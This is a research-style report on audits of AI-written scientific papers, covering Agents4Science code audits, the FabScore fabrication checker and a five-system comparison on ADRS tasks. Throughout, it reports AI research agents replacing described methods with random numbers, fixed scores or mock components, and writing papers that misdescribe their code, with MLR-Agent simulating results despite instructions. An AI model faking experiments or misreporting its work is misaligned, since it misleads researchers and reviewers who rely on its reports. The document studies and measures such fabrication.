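Most of the cases so far come from researchers who ran a system and chose which output to examine. Agents4Science 2025, the online conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper, drew papers from many groups, and its organisers published audits of the code that came with them. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI ran the conference. According to its website, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), it was the first venue to require AI authorship.

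*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) counts 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253. A human expert could also review each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6, and the organisers accepted 48. People could be co-authors, and authors declared how much of the work AI had done. By their account, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the submissions. In the others, a person may have written some of the code or text, so a mismatch between a paper and its code is not always the work of an AI research system.

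### What an audit report contains

Agents4Science's list of papers, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for the result of an "agentic audit on the submitted codebase", with links to the full reports. Several reports list the auditor as Claude Code, the coding assistant that also wrote the experiments for Trehan and Chopra.

A typical report gives an overall risk rating, from low to critical, and lists red flags with file names and line numbers. It assesses whether the code is complete, whether the results look computed or typed in, and whether the implementation agrees with the paper. Many also include questions for the authors. Some add a verdict on "agent reproducibility", which means whether the folder documents how the researchers used AI, including their prompts, and not whether the experiment can be rerun.

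The auditor mainly inspected the code. It could not run submission 197, for example, because it had no access to the paid language model that the code calls. In Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 53, the auditor wrote that the code "executes without errors" but then recommended running the notebook, adding that it was expected to work. The auditor had probably relied on the notebook's saved outputs.

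Two of the reports discussed below are dated 14 October 2025. The organisers had released their decisions on 5 October, so these audits could not have affected acceptance, although they contain advice for reviewers.

Bianchi and colleagues give totals for submissions, scores and suspicious references, but not for the code audits, so the reports below are examples and cannot be used to calculate a rate. Chen and colleagues separately checked 54 of the submissions and found fabrications, which they define broadly, in about 70% of them. The AI reviewers had missed most of these.

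### Random numbers and typed-in scores

Submission 295 describes a search for catalysts among alloys of several metals. In the paper, GPT-4 proposes more than 250 candidates. Density functional theory (DFT), a standard way to calculate a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons, then helps select the good ones. The paper reports that 82% of the candidates were stable, meaning their energy was less than 0.05 electronvolts (eV) per atom above that of the most stable arrangement of the same elements.

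According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on this submission, the code can write input files for DFT programs, but the only calculation it runs uses a much cruder model meant for testing. The energy gap that decides stability comes from a random number generator, in two places and with two different ranges. Simplified:

```
gap = random_between(0.0, 0.2)               # screening script
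gap = max(0, random_between(-0.05, 0.15))    # main pipeline
```

These are placeholders for the central calculation. The auditor also found that the program returns three fixed "mock" candidates when the user has not supplied an OpenAI API key. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the placeholders, because the program would call the model if it had a key, but no key or setting would make it run the DFT calculations.

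The random numbers cannot explain the paper's results either. On average, the first line would make 25% of candidates stable and the second 50%, and with 250 candidates either share would almost never reach 82% by chance. With three candidates, the share could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The folder contains ready-made data files for the figures, but no code that could have produced them. So the code does not implement the described method, and the reported numbers have no known source. The auditor lists manual calculation, different code and fabrication as possible sources, but nothing in the folder shows which is correct.

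For the next two submissions the evidence comes from Chen and colleagues and not from the organisers' audits. Submission 220 presents BiCA, a method for training an AI agent and a human partner to adapt to each other. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, test it on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The agent sees only the squares around it, while a simulated human sees the whole map and sends short messages. BiCA has five components, including one that develops the message code and one that translates the simulated human's internal representations into the agent's. The paper defines the success rate over N episodes as

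SR = (1/N) · Σ 1[episode i reaches the goal within the step limit],

where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It reports 85.5 ± 4.5% for BiCA and 70.3 ± 5.7% for a baseline in which only the AI adapts.

Chen and colleagues found that the evaluation script doesn't count episodes. It starts from a fixed success rate of 0.85 and uses random draws from a normal distribution to simulate the measured values, roughly like this:

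```
success_rate = 0.85 + normal_noise()
```

An agent that never left its starting square would also score about 85%. As before, the code does not match the described method and a number is invented, but here the mismatch is in the evaluation. The reported score would not depend on BiCA's five components even if the code implemented them all correctly. The noise makes this fault harder to see because it produces a believable spread around the average. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference from the baseline, but if the baseline's score came from a similar line, the test compared two constants that the script's author chose. Rerunning the code would again give a figure near 85%.

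Submission 307, on detecting anomalies in networks that change over time, has a plainer version of the same fault. It claims a 15–30% improvement over existing methods on real datasets, measured by F1, a score that falls with both missed anomalies and false alarms. Chen and colleagues found no experiment in the code that makes this comparison. The F1 scores are typed directly into the code, with a label for the paper's own method, and a comment mentions creating synthetic data for demonstration.

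The auditors file this claim under data fabrication because they classify each problem by the earliest stage at which something went wrong. This report calls it an invented result, and counts it as a mismatch only because the code lacks the comparison the paper describes. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that the detector beats its rivals, but the auditors don't say whether the detector itself was implemented as described.

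### A disclosed placeholder and a line that cannot run

Submission 325 proposes a hierarchy of automated checkers, or verifiers, for overseeing AI systems. One of them should use a language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for this submission shows that the code looks for keywords instead:

```
score = 0.7 if claim contains "true", "correct" or "valid" else 0.3
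score = score + random_between(-0.2, 0.2)
```

The noise is never large enough to move a score across 0.5, so the keywords alone determine whether a claim scores above or below it. The search also matches parts of words, so "incorrect" and "invalid" raise the score too. In the saved demonstration, no case was delegated to a lower level of the hierarchy. The demonstration reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 95% in the paper.

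This is clearly a placeholder, but the README discloses that mock verifiers limit the performance figures. The auditor counted this disclosure in the authors' favour and rated the submission medium. However, the paper claims tests on two established benchmarks that the code folder neither contains nor connects to.

The faults in submission 213 look like accidents. The paper uses reinforcement learning to choose investments in office buildings, from design through construction to operation. A neural network with two hidden layers receives a description of the current state, s, and estimates the value of each possible action. In the evaluation, the program should pick the action with the highest estimate. According to Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for this submission, three scripts skip the hidden layers and apply only the last layer to the state. Written out, with W and b for the learned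 weights and ReLU for a function that sets negative numbers to zero:

described: values = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁s + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

submitted: values = W₃s + b₃

The dimensions in the auditor's report suggest that this line would stop the program with an error, rather than produce the wrong estimates on which the auditor concluded the reported evaluation rests. The last layer needs 64 numbers from the layer before it, but the state has only 14, so the multiplication is impossible. The paper's results can't have come from this line. They came from another version of the code or from no run at all. The submission includes neither trained models nor the main output files, and according to a note in the results folder, training was not executed in that environment.

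The mismatch between the paper and the submitted code does not show whether or how the reported experiment went wrong. The auditor found no hardcoded results, and the code contains most of the method described in the paper, with the same hidden layers, learning rate and reward structure. The paper gives the network 20 input features, but the code has 14, which the auditor treated as a documentation error.

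### A close match without results

Submission 197, *Survival of the Useful*, adapts rules from simulations of flocking birds to a group of AI agents that write software tools. Each agent should avoid building tools too similar to its neighbours' (separation), learn from the most successful ones (alignment) and follow a summary of what the whole group is doing (cohesion). An evolutionary step periodically removes the weakest 20% of agents.

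Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on this submission sets these claims beside particular lines of code. The separation rule measures similarity by comparing the words in tool descriptions, as the paper says. The alignment rule picks out leaders in complexity, test results and adoption by other agents. The selection rate is 0.2. The paper scores the complexity of each tool from 0 to 10 as

TCI = C_code + C_iface + C_comp,

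and the code computes the same three terms, worth up to 3, 2 and 5 points. For instance, C_code is 3 · min(1, lines/300), so a tool of 150 lines gets 1.5 points. None of the faults in submission 295 appears here: the score comes from an analysis of the tools that the agents wrote, and each rule can be switched off for an ablation.

The match is not quite as perfect as the auditor said, because the next line of code multiplies the total by a "quality gate", for which the report cites no counterpart in the paper. The report also gives the paper's similarity threshold as 0.3 in one table and 0.45 in another, and marks both as matching. The two values are defaults in different files, so the threshold in a given run could depend on which script launched it. These differences are minor compared with a missing DFT calculation, but a line-by-line comparison should catch them.

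The code matches the method described in the paper, but the results can't be verified because the folder labelled as raw experiment data contained only web pages listing file names, not the files themselves. The paper reports a median tool length of 34 lines with the flocking rules and 38 without, and nobody can trace either figure to a run. The auditor also found no record of AI help in writing the code and thought it looked handwritten, so the case is poor evidence that AI systems can implement their own methods faithfully.

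Submission 291 describes a system for giving advice. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for the submission lists data files but no scripts, although the paper's reproducibility statement promised some. The paper reports that the system agreed with the reference decision in 158 of 162 cases (97.5%), but the submitted data show agreement in 145 (89.5%). One baseline also scores 13 cases higher in the paper than in the data, so the gap between the two methods is the same in both. A different scoring rule could explain this pattern as easily as deliberate inflation could. The mismatch is in the results, and without code it is impossible to tell whether the described method was ever implemented.

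### What the risk ratings measure

The ratings combine several concerns, and a reader looking for method-code mismatches could easily misread them.

| Submission | Auditor's rating | Method in the code | Reported numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 | Critical | DFT replaced by random numbers | No known source |
| 291 | Critical | No code | Contradict the submitted data |
| 213 | High | Mostly present, evaluation broken | No main outputs supplied |
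| 284 | High | Main system matches, analysis scripts missing | Stored on an outside website |
| 325 | Medium | Verifiers replaced by keyword matching | Contradict the demonstration |
| 197 | Medium | Rules and main formula match | No outputs supplied |
| 53 | Low | Statistical tests match | Main statistics match |

Submissions 325 and 197 have the same rating, although one replaces a central component with a placeholder and the other implements its rules as described. Submission 284 has a worse rating than either, mainly because outsiders would find it hard to reproduce. Even if the organisers published a count of critical or high ratings, it would therefore not be a count of mismatches between papers and their code.

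### The auditor's own errors

Submission 284 is *BadScientist*, a system that writes fabricated papers to test whether AI reviewers notice. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the submission lists as a critical problem that its configuration specifies the models gpt-5, o3, o4-mini and gpt-4.1. The auditor wrote that these did not exist in OpenAI's public API "as of January 2025" and advised reviewers to ask whether the names were typos.

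All four models were on sale by 14 October 2025, the date of the report. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April and GPT-5 in August, and the conference had used GPT-5 as one of its three reviewers. The auditor also contradicted itself, because in its report on submission 53 it accepted a study of GPT-4.1-mini agents without objection. The auditing model probably had training data only up to around January 2025 and apparently didn't check the names online.

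The error affects the conclusion, because the supposedly missing models were one of the main reasons for calling the results hard to reproduce. The auditor's other objections still stand. The folder contained no results, only a link to an outside website, and no scripts for calculating the acceptance rates in the paper. The auditor found that the code closely matched the paper's method, with five strategies for making a weak paper look convincing, 25 starting ideas and four papers per idea and strategy. It also flagged the instructions to invent data, which would normally be a warning sign, but the paper says the code does this, and the auditor acknowledged that it was the point of the research.

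Some of the auditor's other inferences are weak too. In submission 295, the main file loads NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, only near the end, and the auditor took this to mean that the pipeline had never run. But Python loads NumPy whenever someone starts the file directly, so the code could have worked. The auditor also treated values with 16 decimal places as a sign of placeholder data, though Python prints ordinary calculated numbers at that length. The reports on submissions 197 and 325 are dated 2024, a year before the conference. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on submission 157 is also dated 2024, yet it cites project records from July and August 2025.

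The finding about random numbers in submission 295 still holds, because the auditor quoted the lines of code and anyone with the folder can check them. The auditor's findings are most reliable when they rest on quoted code, and least reliable when they depend on outside knowledge or a guess about what happened. The reports discussed here don't name a person who checked them before publication.

A later conference built such a check into its process. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes the procedure. Authors fill in a checklist stating which results their code should reproduce and under what conditions. An agent then compares the code with the paper and runs it where feasible. People review every issue the agent raises, and authors have to respond only to the approved ones. The agent then reassesses the submission. *BadScientist*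 could have settled the question of the model names in one sentence.

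## A claim-by-claim check of 144 AI-written papers

Chen and colleagues built FabScore to give a separate verdict on every result a paper reports, whereas the Agents4Science audits rate each submission as a whole. They applied it to 144 papers with available code: 54 Agents4Science submissions and 30 papers from each of three AI research systems. They released a preprint in May 2026 and later presented the work at the AI for Science workshop of ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The figures in the abstract are the same in both versions.

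### From a reported number to a verdict

FabScore uses a coding agent, which in the main evaluation was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent first lists the paper's claims: every number in the results tables, every figure, and any number in the results text that is not in the tables. It skips settings such as the learning rate, because researchers choose those rather than measure them. In the constructed example from the first section, 84.0% and 82.5% would be claims, but the weight of 0.1 would not.

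The agent then inspects the code and any stored outputs. Some claims need nothing more, because the code and logs clearly support or contradict them. For each of the others, the agent starts a new session and runs the smallest command that could settle the matter, without changing the paper's code. An image file in the folder is not enough to confirm a figure. The agent has to find the data behind it or regenerate it. Every claim ends with one of six verdicts:

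- verified: the code, its stored outputs or a new run support the claim;
- data fabrication: the code uses different input data from those in the paper;
- experiment fabrication: the code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper;
- result fabrication: the procedure matches, but the number differs from what the code produced;
- no code files: the folder has no code relevant to the claim;
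- insufficient evidence: some relevant material exists, but not enough to decide.

Chen and colleagues group the last two as unverifiable.

Experiment fabrication is the category closest to method-code mismatch. In the constructed example, it would cover the constant placeholder, the weight-decay substitute and the loss term with a hundredth of its stated weight. A missing component is harder to classify, because the agent is told not to give a fabrication verdict when the relevant code is entirely absent. A training step that lacks its second term visibly contradicts the paper, but if the whole training script is missing, the claim is only unverifiable. A baseline that runs under the new method's name could also count as result fabrication, because the agent is told to put numbers taken from another model's run in that category.

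Besides missing or replaced algorithms, the verdict covers metrics with a wrong formula, models that never existed under the name given, and scripts that crash because of a basic defect.

A claim with several faults gets one label, for the earliest stage that went wrong, in the order data, experiment, result. If the image classifier had trained on invented pictures and its new loss term had returned a constant, its 84.0% would count only as data fabrication. This rule undercounts experiment fabrications only slightly. FabScore found 1,174 of them and 99 data fabrications, so even if all 99 claims also had a faulty experiment, the share of experiment fabrications would rise only from 16.8% to 18.2%. The rule may undercount result fabrications much more, because any of the 1,174 claims could also misreport what the code produced, so the 206 result fabrications are a minimum.

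### Verdicts and causes

FabScore extracted 6,978 claims. It verified 50.0% of them, found 28.8% unverifiable and classified 21.2% as fabricated. Experiment fabrications made up 16.8% of all claims, result fabrications 3.0% and data fabrications 1.4%.

To study the causes, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list common reasons for fabrication and then assign each fabrication to one of them. Among the experiment fabrications, 44.6% had hardcoded or simulated values in place of a component of the experiment. Wrong formulas or metrics accounted for 24.0%, and execution that differed from the description for 18.8%. Unavailable models or datasets and ordinary bugs each accounted for less than 4%.

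The category for differing execution includes steps that the code always skips and values that it calculates but never uses. A constructed example of an unused value:

```
penalty = fairness_penalty(model, x)   # calculated here
loss    = task_loss(model, x, y)       # but never added
```

A wrong formula for F1 distorts the measurement, but the code may still implement the new algorithm as the paper describes it. Simulated values and skipped steps more often mean that part of the experiment never took place. Together, those two causes account for 63.4% of the experiment fabrications, or about 10.7% of all claims.

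The percentages for causes are less certain than the verdicts. The judge saw only each claim and FabScore's explanation of the problem, not the code, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of its choices. They suggest that the systems took shortcuts because many ideas were too complex for them to implement. However, they did not measure complexity, and earlier work by some of the same researchers points to coding problems that can affect simple ideas too. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs of MLR-Agent, one of the three systems in the later audit. When its coding agent ran into runtime errors or missing software, it tended to substitute simulated results, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate any.

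Mock data in place of real data caused 64.6% of the data fabrications. Among the result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with logs or other files already in the folder, so most of the wrong numbers could be detected without running anything. About 21 of the result fabrications (10.2%) conflicted with a new run.

### Five groups of papers

The AI Scientist papers come from the 2024 version, which starts from a human-written code template. MLR-Agent works in four steps (idea, proposal, experiment and paper) and uses a coding agent for the experiment. Its designers kept it simple so that they could compare the underlying models. FARS, built by the company Analemma, is the newest and most elaborate of the three. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that it wrote 166 papers in 417 hours of public operation, at about $1,120 each.

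| Source | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Experiment fabrication | All fabrication | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 34.5% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 9.1% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 47.7% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
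| FARS | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The last column gives the share of papers with at least one fabrication of any of the three kinds, and a single wrong number is enough to include a paper. It therefore doesn't measure how many papers have code that does not implement their method. The 10.0% for FARS is three papers, and none of them contains an experiment fabrication, the verdict closest to method-code mismatch. All the flagged FARS claims, five or six in total, are misreported results. For instance, one paper gives a difference of about 10 percentage points where its own results file has 2.2.

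The accepted Agents4Science papers contain about 90 claims each, compared with 18 for MLR-Agent's papers, so each has more chances to include a fabrication. This helps explain why a larger share of the accepted papers has at least one, although MLR-Agent's rate of fabrication per claim is more than four times as high. The rejected conference papers have a slightly higher rate per claim than MLR-Agent by Chen and colleagues' own figures, although they write that MLR-Agent's rate is the highest.

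They also see a link between fabrication and rejection, with 53.6% of claims fabricated in the rejected papers and 11.7% in the accepted ones, a ratio of almost five to one. But FabScore could not classify 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it did classify, 64% were fabricated in the rejected papers and 37% in the accepted ones, a much smaller ratio. People had also contributed more to the accepted papers. According to Bianchi and colleagues, AI did nearly all the work at every stage in 14.9% of them, compared with 23.3% of all submissions.

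### Templates, newer models or a better system?

Chen and colleagues offer several tentative explanations for the differences between the three systems. One is that the AI Scientist's moderate rate is due to its templates and fixed datasets. This is consistent with the absence of data fabrication in its papers, since the template already contains working code to load the data. But a template also leaves less code to write, so the lower rate may partly reflect less ambitious experiments. Other setups can also prevent data fabrication. FARS had none, and Tang and colleagues gave its agents preinstalled software and local copies of common datasets and models, which removes a frequent reason for inventing data.

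Newer models are another possible explanation, because FARS is the most recent system. But MLR-Agent, which used models from 2025, had four times the rate of experiment fabrication of the AI Scientist, which used models from 2024. Newer models may still help when everything else is equal. MLR-Agent and the AI Scientist each ran with several models, so comparing papers by model within each system would be a fairer test, but Chen and colleagues don't give that breakdown. With 30 papers per system, each model would have only a few.

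FARS is also the only one of the three that Chen and colleagues list as a multi-agent system, and several of its features could plausibly prevent mismatches. Before an experiment starts, a separate agent checks whether the plan follows the proposal. The surrounding software assigns tasks one at a time and checks that the outputs are complete, so the coding agent can't declare the work finished on its own. Before drafting, another agent links each planned claim to its evidence, and the system later compares the manuscript's numbers with the stored results. FARS can also turn a failed hypothesis into a paper, so its agents have less reason to fake a success.

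The audit cannot show which of these features matters, or whether FARS did well because of its unnamed models, since the systems all differ in their models, structure, tasks and starting material. Running FARS on the same proposals with one feature removed at a time would distinguish between these explanations.

The earlier results for MLR-Agent show how much a rate also depends on what is counted. In *MLR-Bench*, an LLM judge with access to the code found synthetic or placeholder data behind the results of eight out of ten tasks. FabScore found fabrications in only half of the MLR-Agent papers. The two checks may have covered different papers, but they also counted different things. A paper that openly reports simulated data agrees with its code, even if its evidence is weak.

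### What the AI reviewers noticed

The AI reviewers at Agents4Science were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. FabScore flagged 1,027 claims in 38 of the 54 papers it examined. Chen and colleagues used an LLM judge to check whether the reviews had criticised the same claims. The reviews had criticised 51.9% of the data fabrications and 32.5% of the result fabrications, but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications (about 90 of 883).

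The reviewers worked mainly from the text. Of the 49 reviews that criticised at least one flagged claim, 63.3% did so because of a contradiction within the paper, and only two compared the text with code. Bianchi and colleagues give a typical example of a contradiction within a paper, in which one submission reported an R² of 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. An evaluation script that draws scores around a fixed value of 0.85 creates no such contradiction, because the same invented scores can appear consistently throughout the paper. Made-up dataset names may be easier to notice, as a reviewer can recognise them without opening the code.

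The conference had also prepared its AI reviewers to predict how people would rate a manuscript, rather than to check its code. Bianchi and colleagues refined the instructions until the models' scores tracked those of human reviewers on earlier ICLR papers, and those human reviewers had not necessarily checked code either.

The 10.2% is a share of claims, so it does not mean that the reviewers overlooked nine out of ten faulty papers. The judge counted a claim only if a review mentioned it specifically, so a general complaint that the experiments looked simulated would not qualify. Criticism of a claim for an unrelated reason would count, even if the reviewer had no idea that the code was wrong. If one faulty function had produced thirty numbers in a paper, a reviewer who questioned one of them would score about 3%, although that objection could have been enough to prompt a closer look. With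 three reviewers per paper, the 38 papers should have had 114 reviews, of which 43% raised at least one of the flagged claims.

### How far to trust the counts

Six people with experience in AI research checked FabScore's detections in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each detection independently and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%. FabScore had labelled both false alarms as result fabrication.

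The checkers changed the label on 23 of the confirmed detections, in every case to experiment fabrication. FabScore had labeled 18 of them as result fabrications and five as data fabrications. Chen and colleagues explain that the agent tended to stop once it found a conflict between a log and a reported number, without looking further into the code. The true share of experiment fabrications among the detected faults is therefore probably somewhat higher than the published figures.

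Precision gives no information about the faults that FabScore missed. That would require its recall, the share of all fabrications present that it detects. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall because people would have had to search every paper in full. However, their comparison with a second coding agent gives a rough upper limit. On the same 30 papers, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, flagged 337 claims, and the human checkers confirmed 270. The papers therefore contained at least 270 fabrications, of which Claude Code had found at most 142:

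recall ≤ 142 / 270 ≈ 53%

This assumes that both agents divided the papers into roughly the same claims. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full evaluation because Codex raised 67 false alarms, mostly where there was too little evidence for a verdict. The choice is sensible for a tool used to accuse papers of fabrication, but it makes the overall rate of 21.2% more likely to be too low than too high.

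The human checkers also did not examine the claims that FabScore had verified. FabScore could have missed a mismatch there if the agent found the reported number in a log and checked nothing else. The 30 papers included the AI Scientist's paper on dual-scale denoising, in which the main numbers match the logs exactly but the upscaling layer does not do what the text describes. Papers with known faults like this one would be an easy way to test FabScore's recall.

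Tang and colleagues recruited human volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers with access to the code, logs and raw outputs. The reviewers recorded integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%). In 22 reviews, they reported "hallucinated methods or baselines", which covers both methods that do not exist in the literature and descriptions that differ materially from the code. No paper had more than three reviewers, so these 22 reviews concern between 8 and 22 papers, or 6% to 16% of those reviewed.

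FabScore found no experiment fabrication in its 30 FARS papers. If 6% of all FARS papers had such a fault, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in six, but at 16% this would happen less than 1% of the time. The two results are therefore compatible only towards the lower end of the range, unless FabScore overlooked some cases. Human reviewers could also object to descriptions without numbers, which FabScore would never extract as claims. On the other hand, Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the reviews into categories, and some of the 22 may concern invented baselines, not mismatches with the code.

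The rates per claim also depend heavily on how many numbers each fault affects. If a table compares five methods on four datasets, and all the scores come from one evaluation function that returns a fixed value plus noise, that one line of code produces 20 experiment fabrications. A paper that never implements its central algorithm but reports only one result adds just one. The 38 flagged Agents4Science papers contain 27 fabricated claims each on average, so 16.8% is the share of reported results affected by an experimental fault, not how often such faults occur. Chen and colleagues do not give the share of papers with at least one experiment fabrication, which would be more useful for measuring method-code mismatch.

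The conference papers, some of them partly human-written, account for 883 of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, and the 27 rejected papers alone account for more than half of the 1,174. In the papers from the three AI research systems, 291 of 3,153 claims (9.2%) were experiment fabrications, but the rate varied widely by system. It was 34.5% for MLR-Agent, 8.5% for the AI Scientist and zero for FARS.

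## Five research systems audited on the same tasks

The systems in Chen and colleagues' audit used different models and worked on different problems. In May 2026, Meng and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research released an audit that removed both differences. They gave five AI research systems the same five problems and the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each system three times on each problem, which produced 75 papers, 15 per system. One of the five systems, ScientistOne, is their own.

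The problems come from ADRS, a benchmark of research questions about running computer systems efficiently:

- Prism: placing several language models on a group of graphics processors;
- Cloudcast: copying data between cloud regions at the lowest cost;
- EPLB: spreading work evenly among the specialised subnetworks of a large model;
- LLM-SQL: rearranging a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation;
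- TXN: ordering database transactions so that the whole batch finishes sooner.

Each problem comes with starter code and an evaluator, a program that scores solutions. A solution is usually a single algorithm, called a solver, so it is fairly clear what the method section should describe. In a typical machine learning paper, the method may be spread across the model, the training loop and the data preparation, so rates from this audit may not apply to such papers.

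The four rival systems divide the work differently. AutoResearchClaw goes through its 23 stages in order. DeepScientist is a single agent with separate instructions for coding and writing. AI-Researcher has specialised agents for surveying the literature, coding and writing. AI Scientist-v2, which wrote *Compositional Regularization*, searches a tree of experiments. The team had to adapt all four to ADRS. DeepScientist needed only new prompts and AutoResearchClaw two small patches, but the team changed or created 16 source files for AI Scientist-v2 and patched 19 for AI-Researcher. Each system had up to 20 rounds to improve its solver. The team restarted 16 of the 75 runs after technical failures, but never to get a better score.

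### Matching methods and reproducing scores

To check a method, an LLM judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the paper's method section with the solver's code without running it. It gave several independent verdicts on each paper, and the majority verdict counted. The judge was told to accept simplifications and to fail a paper only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code.

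Separately, the team ran each solver again and compared the result with the score in the paper. The two could differ by at most

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|),

where s̄ is the average score over five runs of the evaluator and σ is their standard deviation. A noisy evaluator therefore allows a larger difference. This check left out EPLB, whose score depends partly on how fast the solver runs on a particular machine, so it covered 12 papers per system.

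| System | Method matches code | Score reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 15 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 5 of 15 | 11 of 12 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 15 (not comparable) | 5 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 12 of 15 | 9 of 12 |
| ScientistOne | 14 of 15 | 12 of 12 |

DeepScientist's results show that a reproducible score is weak evidence that a paper describes its method accurately. Eleven of its scores reproduced, but only five of its papers match their code, so at least six papers report a reproducible score for a method that their code does not implement.

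The order of the top two systems, ScientistOne and AI-Researcher, is uncertain. They differ by two papers, and if both had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would appear about 60% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. A gap at least as large as the one between AI-Researcher and DeepScientist, 12 papers against 5, would appear only about 2.5% of the time. That figure is a little too low because the test treats each system's 15 papers as independent, although they cover only five problems.

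### Why AI Scientist-v2 is not comparable

Meng and colleagues advise readers to leave AI Scientist-v2 out of the method comparison. Its instructions are written for machine learning experiments, and in most of the first runs it trained neural networks instead of solving the ADRS problems. The team rewrote those instructions, but the code it submitted still had tuning loops and experiment tracking around the solver. The judges often counted this extra code as a departure from the paper.

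The appendix gives a second, arguably more serious reason. AI Scientist-v2 chooses its best program by asking a language model, which considers factors such as plot quality as well as the score. The auditors added a rule that picks the program with the highest score, but the writing stage still used information about the language model's choice. In all 15 runs, the program picked by the rule and the one chosen by the language model contained different algorithms. The team later fixed the problem but did not regenerate the papers. Many of the ten failures may therefore come from the adaptation and not from the way AI Scientist-v2 normally works.

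The five passes are puzzling for the same reason. The two programs may have been close variants in those runs, or the judges may have overlooked the differences.

AI Scientist-v2 did make a related error on its own, sometimes reporting a score from the wrong program. Its writing stage receives results from the whole search, including the ablations. In one Prism paper, the chosen program scored 22.79, but the paper reports 25.39, which came from an ablation. Four of the seven papers whose scores failed to reproduce had this error. One of the four reported a score worse than the true one.

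### The STAR paper

The most detailed case is an AutoResearchClaw paper on TXN. Each database transaction reads some data items, called keys, and writes others. Two transactions conflict if they use the same key and at least one writes to it. Conflicting transactions may have to wait for each other, so a good order shortens the total time and raises the score.

The paper presents a scheduler called STAR with three distinctive parts. The first is a bitwise encoding, which represents the keys of each transaction as the bits of an integer. If R and W are the integers for the keys a transaction reads and writes, a few fast operations can test whether transactions a and b conflict:

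(W_a AND (R_b OR W_b)) OR (R_a AND W_b) ≠ 0

The second part is a surrogate cost model, a formula that estimates the cost of a schedule without simulating it. The paper says the formula runs in constant time, so an estimate should take no longer for a thousand transactions than for ten. The third part finds "anchor" transactions, which write to heavily contested keys, and spaces them evenly through the schedule.

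Meng and colleagues found none of these parts in the code. Reduced to a sketch, the difference looks like this:

```
# described in the paper
conflict = bits_a & bits_b
cost     = quick_estimate(schedule)
schedule = spread_evenly(write_heavy)

# submitted
conflict = set_a & set_b
cost     = full_simulation(schedule)
schedule = group_together(read_heavy)
```

The first difference matters least, because Python's ordinary sets give the same answer as the bitwise test, only more slowly. A lenient auditor might have treated it as an implementation detail if the paper had not presented the encoding as part of its contribution.

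The missing cost model has larger consequences. A full simulation takes longer as the number of transactions grows, so a reader with a large database would be misled about how well the method scales. The search also used exact costs, so its result is not evidence that a quick estimate would be accurate enough.

The third difference is in the scheduling idea itself. The paper recommends spreading out transactions that write to contested keys, but nobody tested this. The code instead groups transactions around keys that many of them read.

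The paper reports a score of 3,311, but the code averaged 3,214 when the team reran it. The difference of about 3% is just outside the permitted range, so the paper failed the score check too. Scores on this task vary by 2–3% between runs because the scheduling uses unseeded random choices, so someone who reran the code would probably attribute the difference to chance. The solver did improve on the human expert's score of 2,725, but the three techniques the paper credits had no part in that gain. The best solvers from the other four systems scored between 3,906 and 4,311.

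Another AutoResearchClaw paper reports a score of 1,538,006.69 on LLM-SQL, where scores run from 0 to 1. The system had summed an internal measure and presented the total as the benchmark score. Anyone who knows the scale can reject that number without opening the code, whereas STAR's 3,311 gives readers no reason to be suspicious.

### A rejected ablation and an absent language model

An AutoResearchClaw paper on Prism swaps its final method with its ablation. Both versions use GRASP, a standard search procedure that repeatedly builds a solution with some random choices and then improves it. The paper calls its final method "GRASP Without Symbiosis" and describes the version with symbiosis as a rejected alternative. The code creates a `SymbioticGRASPPacker` object, so it runs the rejected version. The cause could be as simple as submitting the wrong file, but a reader who followed the paper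 would remove a component that the submitted solver still uses.

Another of the system's papers describes beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at each step, together with Edmonds' algorithm for finding the lowest-weight directed tree that connects a source to every destination. The code uses greedy edge penalisation, which makes one locally attractive choice at a time and adds penalties to connections to steer those choices. Beam search can drop an early choice that turns out badly, but a greedy method keeps no alternatives, so the paper describes a more thorough search than the one that ran.

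ScientistOne's one failure is a Cloudcast paper. It describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the submitted solver is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. A reader who wanted to use the solver would expect to pay for model calls and might credit the model with the quality of the routes.

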